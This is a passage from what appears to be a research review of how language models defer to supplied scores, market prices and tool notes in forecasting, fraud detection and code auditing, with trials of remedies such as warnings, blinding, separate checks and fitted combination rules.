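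But 76 questions is a small sample, and searching for news about past events can reveal what happened next. The developers estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed this. On a harder set of 322 heavily traded markets, with forecasts on five dates each, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. Even there, combining the two worked better than using either alone, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price did not.

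### Copying on ForecastBench

Karger and colleagues ran the same models on ForecastBench with and without the crowd's forecast in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked to reason before answering, scored 0.133 on the 76 market questions without the forecast and 0.107 with it (lower is better). Even with the forecast, it did worse than the 0.096 that *AIA Forecaster* reports for the market price alone. Adding news articles to the prompt with the forecast didn't help (0.112), perhaps because the price already reflected the news.

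The scoring probably exaggerated the benefit. When a market question had not yet resolved, the benchmark scored a forecast by its distance from the platform's latest crowd forecast, so a model that repeated the crowd's number would have scored well even if the crowd later proved wrong.

By 2025, some models were repeating the market forecasts they were given almost exactly. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts. The two were identical on 26 of 122 questions, and the median gap was half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model on market questions, although the leaderboard included several newer models.

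Copying the supplied market forecasts is not necessarily over-reliance. GPT-4.5's rank suggests that models whose forecasts differed more from the market's mostly did worse as a result. But copying wasn't the best policy available, because the supplied forecasts were typically ten days old and the market had since moved.

When models copy a supplied forecast, their accuracy scores become a poor guide to their own ability. Bastani and colleagues estimate that the leading models improved by 0.015 Brier points a year on market questions when they could see the market forecast, and by 0.036 when they couldn't. The first figure alone would understate the improvement in the models' own forecasting by more than half.

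*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, uses ForecastBench's public data to calculate what a model would have scored by copying the price it was given. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. In 30 runs, the benchmark's own models answered the same resolved questions with and without the price. Their median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

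These models were barely better on their own than a forecaster who always answers 50%. Nearly all their accuracy came from the price, and their changes to it made the forecasts worse.

Dominus also tested 527 forecasters on the benchmark individually, including systems from outside teams. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. The post describes that price as the one the forecasters were shown, but the test used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Against the price in the prompt, which is a fairer standard, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than copying that price would have.

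A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the median superforecaster (someone with a long record of accurate forecasts) on market questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The system's index in August was 76.6, against 75.6 for the superforecasters, who had also seen the market price.

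Cassi's system, which searches for current information and combines several models, therefore appears to add information to the number. The comparison with people is less reliable because the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and answered different questions. The institute itself considers the results more consistent with parity than with a lead for the AI system.

### Information that the price lacks

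A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information the price lacks. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, tests for such information on ForecastBench. It fits one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the language model's forecast. Each statistical model's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what happened.

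information added = (log-likelihood with both − log-likelihood with the price alone) / number of forecasts

Adding any variable to such a model improves the fit a little, even if the variable is pure noise, so the preprint subtracts the improvement that noise would produce.

Across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the language models added an average of 0.0012, equivalent to raising the probability of the actual outcome by about 0.1%, for example from 60% to 60.07%. The figure did not rise as newer models joined. Superforecasters added 0.091, or roughly 10%, but only in a single round with 56 market questions. In the preprint's comparison of both groups on those questions, the confidence interval for the difference ran from almost zero (0.004) to 0.177.

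The preprint also compared 46 pairs of set-ups that differed only in whether the prompt contained the price. Including the price moved the forecasts about 8 percentage points closer to it and made them more accurate, improving the Brier score by 0.033. With or without the price in the prompt, the forecasts added almost no information beyond the price itself.

Most of the forecasts in that analysis came from models without search. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) gave three recent, stronger models the crowd's forecast and search tools, and averaged five attempts at each question. In one version, the model also kept a written record of its current probability and the evidence on each side, and updated it after every search. The table gives the Brier Index on 200 market questions, on which the crowd's forecast alone scored 81.5.

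| Model shown the crowd's forecast | Search only | Search and a written record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 |

With search alone, all three models scored below the crowd forecast they had been given. Adding the written record raised both Gemini models above it but not GPT-5.4, and Murphy doesn't know why. The advantage over the crowd may be luck, since the 2.3-point lead of Murphy's full system, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not statistically significant on these questions. Search alone is therefore not enough to make even one of the better models of 2026 improve on a supplied forecast.

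*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) had more success with a narrower kind of question. It studied mention markets, where people bet on which words will come up, for instance in a company's earnings call. The researchers told a language model to start from the market's probability and revise it using relevant texts. A mixture of the two probabilities that stayed close to the market's consistently beat the market price. The revisions must have contained useful information, but the result doesn't show that they were the right size, because the researchers scaled them down afterwards.

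### Classifier labels and statistical estimates

A classifier's output can improve a language model's answers. *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced SuperICL, which trains a small classifier on all the labelled examples for a task and puts its label and confidence in the larger model's prompt. The prompt has room for only some of those examples, so the classifier has usually learned more about how the task's labels are assigned than the larger model can learn from the prompt, and it makes sense for the larger model to keep the classifier's label most of the time.

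Whether the language model adds anything depends on its overrides, the cases in which it gives a different label from the classifier's.

change in accuracy = override rate × (share of overrides that are right − share that replace a correct label)

Suppose a fraud detector is right 90% of the time and a language model overrides 5% of its verdicts. Accuracy rises by 3 points to 93% if 80% of those overrides are right, but falls by 1 point if only 40% are. With two possible labels, the model has to be right in more than half of its overrides to raise accuracy. The threshold can be lower with three or more labels, because some overrides replace one wrong label with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

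A model's overrides can be very accurate even when it defers to the detector far too much. If a model overrides one verdict in 200 and is always right, accuracy rises by half a percentage point and nearly all the detector's errors remain. A useful report therefore gives both the override rate and the accuracy of the overrides.

The money-laundering experiments by Chaughule and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often a model would override a score and how often it would be right to do so. If the detector is right 90% of the time, Llama 70B would override about 9% of the scores on the typology cases under the pipeline prompt, and about nine in ten of those overrides would be right. Llama 8B would override almost no scores.

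The fourth score in the comparison, the simple average, requires probabilities, because two labels that disagree produce a tie. Suppose the model's probability of fraud is 0.20. If the detector gives 0.95, the average is 0.575 and the transaction looks fraudulent, but if the detector gives 0.55, the average is 0.375 and it looks innocent. The average overrides the detector mainly when the detector's probability is close to 0.5. An experimenter can check whether a language model does the same by reporting how often it overrides the detector when the detector's confidence is high and when it is low.

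How much a supplied number helps also depends on what the model could work out without it. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) compared two statistical models that forecast company earnings, one with a short history of public data and one that could use longer histories and more complex patterns. Across 58,807 company quarters, adding current market data, such as the share price, cut the first model's squared error by 0.60% and the second's by 0.14%. A supplied number may therefore help a weak model much more than a strong one, and the strong model may be right to give it less weight.

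The same paper gave two language models a private research estimate of a company's next earnings surprise. When the prompt also contained the company's past market returns, the newer model responded to the estimate about 6% less than the older one did. The estimate was hypothetical, so the actual earnings can't show which model's response was closer to the right size.

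## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

To show that a remedy is worth using, a trial has to measure accuracy under both right and wrong scores.

In the minimal test, the model was right in 97% of cases with a correct score and 30% with a wrong one. A new instruction might raise accuracy with wrong scores to 60% but lower accuracy with correct scores to 92%. Overall accuracy would then fall from 90.3% to 88.8% if the detector is right 90% of the time, but rise from 76.9% to 82.4% if it is right only 70% of the time. Many trials have used only wrong or random numbers, so they can show that a remedy reduces deference but not whether a developer should adopt it.

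### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to reword the prompt. Sometimes this only requires deleting an instruction. The neutral prompt in the money-laundering audit, for example, dropped the order to match a risk tier. Most trials instead add an instruction to a prompt that never told the model to follow the score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried adding two different instructions to the prompt of a GPT-4.1 judge. The first was to analyse the text step by step, assessing each criterion separately, before giving a rating. The second was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. Under each prompt, the judge rated one summary 100 times without metadata and 400 times with metadata that included a prior score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

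| Prompt | Mean rating, no metadata | Mean rating, metadata | Shift | Change in rating per point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.27 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.01 |

Step-by-step reasoning increased the shift by almost half, but mostly because the judge rated the summary higher without metadata. Its rating with metadata was nearly the same as under the original prompt. The last column is more worrying because ratings given with prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9 now differed by about 1.5 points instead of 0.8, so on this text the reasoning gave the prior score more influence.

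With the warning, the value of the prior score no longer affected the rating, but the metadata still lowered it by nearly half a point. The warning also raised ratings when there was no metadata to disregard, so the average rating with metadata was just above the 4.0 needed for acceptance. The warning had mainly made the judge more lenient, but a developer who looked only at that average might conclude that it had removed the bias.

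The step-by-step prompt used 17.7% more tokens than the original, and the warning used 6.2% more. One summary is not enough to rank the two prompts in general.

The same instructions had different effects with the marketing messages, where the judge chose a category and the metadata contained a wrong label. The table shows the number of correct verdicts out of 441, calculated from the study's percentages.

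| Prompt | Without a label | With a wrong label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 215 | 175 | −40 |
| Step by step | 231 | 187 | −44 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 | −16 |

With the warning, GPT-4.1 lost no accuracy on the 219 messages that the earlier classifier had got right. It judged 163 of them correctly with or without the wrong label, and the induced-error rate fell from 10.2% to 4.3%. The improvement over the original prompt was 7.8 points (95% interval 1.8 to 13.7). The remaining loss of 16 came from the other 222 messages, where the classifier's mistakes still kept GPT-4.1 from making some corrections. Step-by-step reasoning had no clear effect on the loss in the first 219.

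The warning raised the number of correct verdicts from 25 to 50 on the messages that the classifier had misjudged. The judge never saw a correct label, so the warning's effect on the other messages is unknown. Correct labels might fix up to 52 of the judge's errors on those messages, so if the warning made the judge disregard them, it could lose more correct verdicts than the 25 it gained.

Lou and Sun tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the 12 questions that came with another player's prediction. They tried four prompts, which told the models to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to reflect on their answers and correct them, or to ignore the prediction. The answers still followed the predictions under all four. When two predictions were 8 apart and the prompt told the models to ignore them, both models gave average answers exactly 8 apart.

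When GPT-4o was told to ignore the prediction, the gap between its high and low answers widened on nine of the 12 questions. This may be partly due to the wording, since the original prompt attributed the prediction to someone such as "Tom", while the new instruction said it came from an expert.

The fifth remedy put both predictions in the prompt. On the question whose predictions were 16 apart, GPT-4 answered 68 with no prediction and 68.5 with both. When it reasoned step by step with only one prediction, it answered about 61 or 76, depending on which one it was given. With both predictions, its answers were close to its unaided answers on the eight questions where one prediction was above the unaided answer and the other was below. On the other four questions its answers were not close to the unaided ones, and one rose from 234,700 to about 453,500.

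GPT-4 may have averaged the two predictions, which would mean it was still relying on them. The method also needs a second number that errs in the opposite direction. A detector supplies only one score, and adding an invented opposite would cancel a correct score as much as a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues tested remedies on two small models using their 100 anchoring questions. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the anchor had a clear effect.

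| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8 | 43.0 |
| Relevant background knowledge | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| A second turn to improve the answer | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| Setting a standard first, then answering | 24.7 | 40.8 |

The last remedy, asking the model to decide how it would judge the question before answering it, was the only one that helped much, and only with Llama. In Qwen, it reduced anchoring to the figure in a higher-or-lower question (from 43% of questions to 35%) but increased the effect of irrelevant numbers (from 35% to 50%). The researchers also tried DoLa, which chooses each token by contrasting the predictions of an early layer with those of the final one. The totals changed by at most 4 points, rising in Llama and falling slightly or staying the same in Qwen.

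### A remedy that failed its second test

The vulnerability study shows how easily a trial can exaggerate a prompt's benefit. Liu and Gao first tested four ways of presenting the static analyser's notes to DeepSeek chat. The most successful, reframing, replaced each assurance that a check was present with a statement that the tool had reported one and a request that the model verify it.

With false assurances in the prompt, reframing raised accuracy on vulnerable functions from 64% to 82%. Sixteen verdicts changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, a statistically significant improvement even after correcting for testing several prompts (p = 0.001). An instruction to quote the code before relying on a note raised accuracy by 11 points, which was not statistically significant. Printing the cited line beside each note had no effect, even though the line contradicted the false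 claim.

The researchers then tested reframing on functions they hadn't used to select it. Accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, as ten wrong verdicts became correct and five correct ones became wrong (p = 0.30).

The researchers had chosen the best of four prompts and measured its benefit on the same 83 functions. A prompt that does well partly by luck is more likely to be chosen, and that part of its benefit doesn't carry over to new cases. The correction for multiple tests guards against mistaking luck for an effect, but it doesn't reduce an inflated estimate. False assurances also did slightly less damage in the second sample, which left less for the prompt to recover. Reframing may still have a small benefit, but 66 functions are too few to establish it.

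### Withholding the score

Hiding the score stops the judge from copying it but also removes the information it provides. Hiding it makes sense only if the judge can read the rest of the evidence or another part of the system uses the score later.

Liu and Gao tried a partial version, which removed every assurance from the notes and kept the analyser's concerns. It didn't improve accuracy on functions that had come with false assurances, and it lowered vulnerability detection by 10 points when the notes were true and relevant (p = 0.021). In this experiment, each false assurance had replaced a true concern about the vulnerable code, and deleting the assurance didn't restore that concern.

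In the money-laundering audit, Chaughule and colleagues hid the score completely. On the readable typology cases, Qwen 14B under the neutral prompt flagged 99% of violating cases and almost none of the compliant ones. On the Bitcoin transactions, it had only anonymous features, so without the score it had no usable basis for a verdict.

The researchers tested a redesigned pipeline, which they call blind-first, on the 120 Bitcoin transactions. It hides all scores from the judge, applies the wallet rule separately, and sends a case to a human when the judge and the rule disagree or when the gate finds that the cited clauses don't support a flag. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a transaction reached a human, for review or as an escalation.

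| Judge and pipeline | 80 licit controls | 8 illicit transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 50 | 35 |
| Llama 8B, blind-first | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 14B, original | 57 | 45 |
| Qwen 14B, blind-first | 73 | 100 |

Llama flagged every transaction once the score was hidden, so the new pipeline caught all eight illicit ones by sending everything to a human. Qwen was more selective, but a bank would still have to review nearly three quarters of the licit controls. The sample had only eight illicit transactions, so it is also unclear how many Qwen would catch in a larger one.

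### How a hidden score leaks through the evidence

Hiding the score from the judge doesn't make the judgement independent if another component saw the score first. The investigator agent saw it before gathering the judge's evidence.

Chaughule and colleagues checked for leakage using 14 features of the investigation's form, such as the number of wallet lookups and tool errors and whether the agent reached its step limit. None of these features contained a score, but a classifier trained on them still distinguished transactions with high scores from those with low scores, with an AUC of 0.80. When the researchers shuffled the high and low labels, the AUC fell to 0.49, which is chance level.

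In a simpler check, the researchers changed the hidden score from 0.1 to 0.9 while keeping the evidence fixed, and all 600 of the judge's replies stayed identical. This showed that the score no longer reached the judge's prompt directly. It couldn't detect the original score's influence on the investigation, because the investigation had already taken place.

Qwen flagged 72% of licit transactions with high hidden scores and 37% of those with low ones. It may have responded to traces of the score in the evidence the investigator collected, or to real differences between the transactions. High-scoring transactions might also have more wallets to look up, which would leave similar traces even if the investigator never saw the score. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the investigator the same transaction twice with different scores and comparing the evidence it collects.

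The score also affected which regulations the pipeline retrieved, because the pipeline built its search queries from the risk tier. On the typology cases, those queries found only 14% of the relevant clauses, while queries built from the facts found 52%. The risk-tier queries also returned the same clauses for a violating case and its compliant counterpart, so they didn't help the judge tell the two apart.

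A pipeline that is meant to produce a blind judgement therefore has to keep the score out of several earlier steps:

- The investigator must not see the score in its prompt or in the output of its tools.
- The search budget and stopping rule must not depend on the score.
- Retrieval queries must come from the facts of the case.
- The judge should not see logs, error counts or other traces of an investigation that used the score.

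The selection of cases can also leak the score. If a bank sends the judge only transactions that the detector scored above 0.7, and the prompt describes them as alerts, the judge can infer that the score was high. Mixing in some unmarked low-scoring cases would make that inference less reliable.

Experimenters also have to keep the true labels hidden from the investigator. In 17 of 154 investigations, one of the investigator's tools returned fields derived from those labels. Rerunning those 17 without the fields changed the result for one illicit transaction and no licit ones, so the leak probably had little effect on the audit's conclusions.

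### Answering first and checking separately

A pipeline can also withhold the score until the model has answered. Liu and Gao tested this on a development set, a group of functions set aside for comparing remedies. DeepSeek chat first audited each function without notes, then reconsidered its verdict with them.

This order helped the model use good evidence. With all the true notes, its accuracy was 5 points higher than when it saw the notes from the start (p = 0.023). Under false assurances, accuracy also rose by about 5 points, much less than with the best remedy on the same functions. The researchers did not retest this order on new cases.

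Committing to an answer first can preserve mistakes as well as correct judgements, a risk that these functions may not have exposed. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma was much less likely to give up its first answer when it could see that answer. In the earlier 100-case example, a model that always kept its first answers would avoid eight errors but lose 18 corrections.

The best-tested remedy in the vulnerability study moved the checking into a separate call. It works as follows:

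1. The model receives the function and the notes, and checks each claim against the code. It marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear.
2. A second call audits the function. Its prompt contains the notes that survived the check and a separate list of the claims that the code contradicts.

The idea fits Kawada and Kellis's finding that models often use answers they would reject if asked to check them. On the development set, the procedure raised accuracy under false assurances from 59% to 72%. A version that silently dropped the refuted claims gained only 6 points, so much of the improvement seems to come from stating explicitly that a claim was wrong. When the model also answered first, the gain was again only 6 points.

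After reframing failed, Liu and Gao settled on the procedure and their hypotheses before running a final test on 300 unseen pairs of functions.

| Model and notes | Usual presentation | Separate check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chat, false assurances | 54% | 66% | +12 points (p = 0.002) |
| DeepSeek chat, true relevant notes | Baseline | Same accuracy | 0 points |
| Qwen Plus, false assurances | 78% | 84% | +6 points (p = 0.13) |
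| Qwen Plus, true notes on vulnerable code | Baseline | Lower accuracy | −5 points (p = 0.11) |

This is good evidence that the procedure helps DeepSeek chat with this kind of note, but the evidence for Qwen Plus is weak. The possible 5-point loss when the notes are true would matter in a system whose notes are usually right.

The 12-point gain probably reflects more than reduced deference. On the test functions, false assurances had lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by only about 6 points compared with true notes, so the separate check more than restored the lost accuracy. When the first call refutes an assurance, the audit prompt in effect identifies a missing safety check, which points directly to the vulnerability. A refuted claim about some harmless part of the code would be less useful.

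The procedure doubles the number of calls, although the checking call produces a short reply. It could also discard correct warnings, since DeepSeek chat rejected nearly half of the analyser's correct warnings when asked to check them. This did not lower DeepSeek chat's accuracy in the final test, but a developer should measure the effect for each model.

The procedure doesn't suit a score supplied alone, because it contains no specific claim to check. Even if the detector also supplies the features behind the score, the checking call can't show whether the detector gave an accurate fact too much weight. That requires data on how the detector's scores compare with the truth.

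### Combining the score and the judgement outside the model

A developer can take the weighting away from the language model. The model judges the case from blinded evidence and gives a probability. A separate program then uses a fixed rule to combine that probability with the score.

The simplest rule is to take an average. In the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, averaging did slightly better than letting the models revise their own forecasts, although it would probably not have matched the search-equipped system in *AIA Forecaster*.

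An average gives the detector and the model equal weight, however good they are. If the developer has past cases with known outcomes, a logistic regression can estimate better weights:

logit(p) = c + w₁ × logit(s) + w₂ × logit(j)

Here, s is the detector's score, j is the model's blind judgement and p is the combined probability. The regression fits c, w₁ and w₂ to maximise the probability of the known outcomes. If both inputs were calibrated and their evidence independent, the two weights would be close to 1 and c would be minus the logit of the base rate, as in the earlier equation. An overconfident source gets a smaller weight. If the two sources rely on the same evidence, the weights shrink so that it isn't counted twice.

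Suppose the regression weights are 0.5 for the detector and 0.8 for the model, with c equal to 0. The detector scores a transaction 0.90, and the model estimates the probability of fraud at 0.15.

| Step | Detector | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Logit | +2.20 | −1.73 |
| Fitted weight | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weighted logit | +1.10 | −1.39 |

The weighted logits add up to −0.29, which corresponds to a probability of 0.43, so the system clears the transaction. Averaging the probabilities would give 0.525 and flag it. Adding the logits without the fitted weights would give 0.61 and also flag it. The regression gives a different result because past cases showed that this detector's scores were too extreme.

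The regression can also show that a judgement is worthless. With the score hidden, Llama 8B flagged illicit and licit Bitcoin transactions at nearly the same rate, so a regression fitted to its verdicts would give them a weight near zero and rely on the detector.

If the model gives only a verdict, the developer can sample it several times and use the share of flags as the probability. A share of 0 or 1 has an infinite logit, but adding half a flag and half a clearance to the counts avoids this. Five clearances then give 0.5/6, or about 0.08. The developer should test the fitted rule on cases not used to fit it, and refit it if the detector, the model or the prompt changes.

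Chaughule and colleagues tested a related idea with a regression that combined ten features of the transaction graph but left out the language model's judgement. On 1,433 difficult transactions from a later period, it flagged 38.3% of the illicit ones and 12.0% of the licit ones, a ratio of 3.2, compared with 1.8 for the pipeline's wallet rule. The training data included only 56 illicit cases, and the researchers call the regression a proof of concept. The result supports fitting weights to past outcomes instead of relying on one fixed threshold, but it doesn't show that a blind language model would add anything.

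Combining the supplied score with the model's judgement outside the model can't create information the model lacks, as with the forecasts that added almost nothing to the market price. But it limits the damage, because a model that contributes nothing receives almost no weight.

A fitted rule has two other weaknesses. It uses the same weights for every case, so it can reflect decisive evidence only if the model's blind probability is extreme. Also, a bank may know the truth only for the transactions it investigated, many of which had high scores, and weights fitted to those may be wrong for the transactions it didn't investigate.

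Having people review disagreements avoids fixed weights but takes time. In the 100-case example, reviewers who decided all 26 disagreements correctly would raise the number of right answers from 90 to 98. Review becomes impractical when the model flags almost everything, as it did in the blind-first trial.

### Training models to weigh supplied information

Fine-tuning could teach a model to use scores selectively without extra calls. The trials by Huang et al. and by Nguyen and Kim used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

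Huang and colleagues trained models on their own unanchored answers. On held-out questions, the share with clear anchoring fell from 34.7% to 33.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.0% to 37.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. All of this small improvement came from questions with irrelevant numbers. The figure in a higher-or-lower question influenced both models as often as before.

Nguyen and Kim trained 96 versions of two small models to classify tweets with or without background text in the prompt. The harm from the text shrank over three passes through the training data, but 25 of the 48 versions of the larger model still did worse with the text than without it. Chance would produce about half if the text no longer had any effect, so this count by itself isn't strong evidence that harm remained.

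Neither experiment trained models on a mixture of right and wrong scores. A model trained only on wrong scores could learn to ignore or even invert them, and one trained on scores that were nearly always right could learn to copy them. The training data would need to include readable cases where the evidence contradicts the score and unreadable cases where following a good score is the best policy.

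Chaughule and colleagues point to a paper on this kind of selective trust, *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun and colleagues, 2026). Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. For a risk score, the better answer would be the one that matches the ground truth, whether or not it agrees with the score.

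### Newer models

The trials give little guidance on the strongest models of 2026. Liu and Gao tested no remedies on their seven newer models. The closest thing to a trial on current models is Murphy's forecasting experiment, in which keeping a written record helped two Gemini models but not GPT-5.4. Murphy didn't vary the crowd's forecast, so the gain may come from better research rather than better weighting of that forecast.

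The table summarises the main trials. "Wrong" includes random numbers and false notes, and "replication" means a test on new cases or another model.

| Remedy and trial | Models tested | Effect under wrong scores | Effect under right scores | Replicated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (Kapetanovic and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | Larger numeric shift, no clear change with labels | Not tested | Lou and Sun also found no clear benefit |
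| Warning to disregard metadata (Kapetanovic and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | Numeric shift remained, loss with labels fell from 40 verdicts to 16 | Not tested | No |
| Instruction to ignore a prediction (Lou and Sun) | GPT-4, GPT-4o | Answers still followed it | Not tested | Failed in both models |
| Setting a standard first (Huang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Anchoring fell 10 points in Llama, rose 1 in Qwen | Not tested | Failed in the second model |
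| Reframing assurances (Liu and Gao) | DeepSeek chat | +18 points at first | No significant loss | Failed on new functions |
| Hiding the score (Chaughule and colleagues) | Llama 8B, Qwen 14B | No direct influence, but the evidence leaked the score | The score's information is lost | Large review load with both models |
| Answering before seeing notes (Liu and Gao) | DeepSeek chat | About +5 points | +5 points with all true notes | No |
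| Separate check, with refuted claims shown (Liu and Gao) | DeepSeek chat, Qwen Plus | +12 points for DeepSeek, +6 for Qwen (not significant) | No change for DeepSeek, possible loss for Qwen | Yes for DeepSeek, unconfirmed for Qwen |
| Averaging outside the model (Schoenegger and colleagues) | GPT-4, Claude 2 | Not reported separately | Slightly better than revision over all forecasts | Same result in both models |
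| Fine-tuning on unanchored answers (Huang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Anchoring 1 to 3 points lower | Not tested | Small effect in both models |
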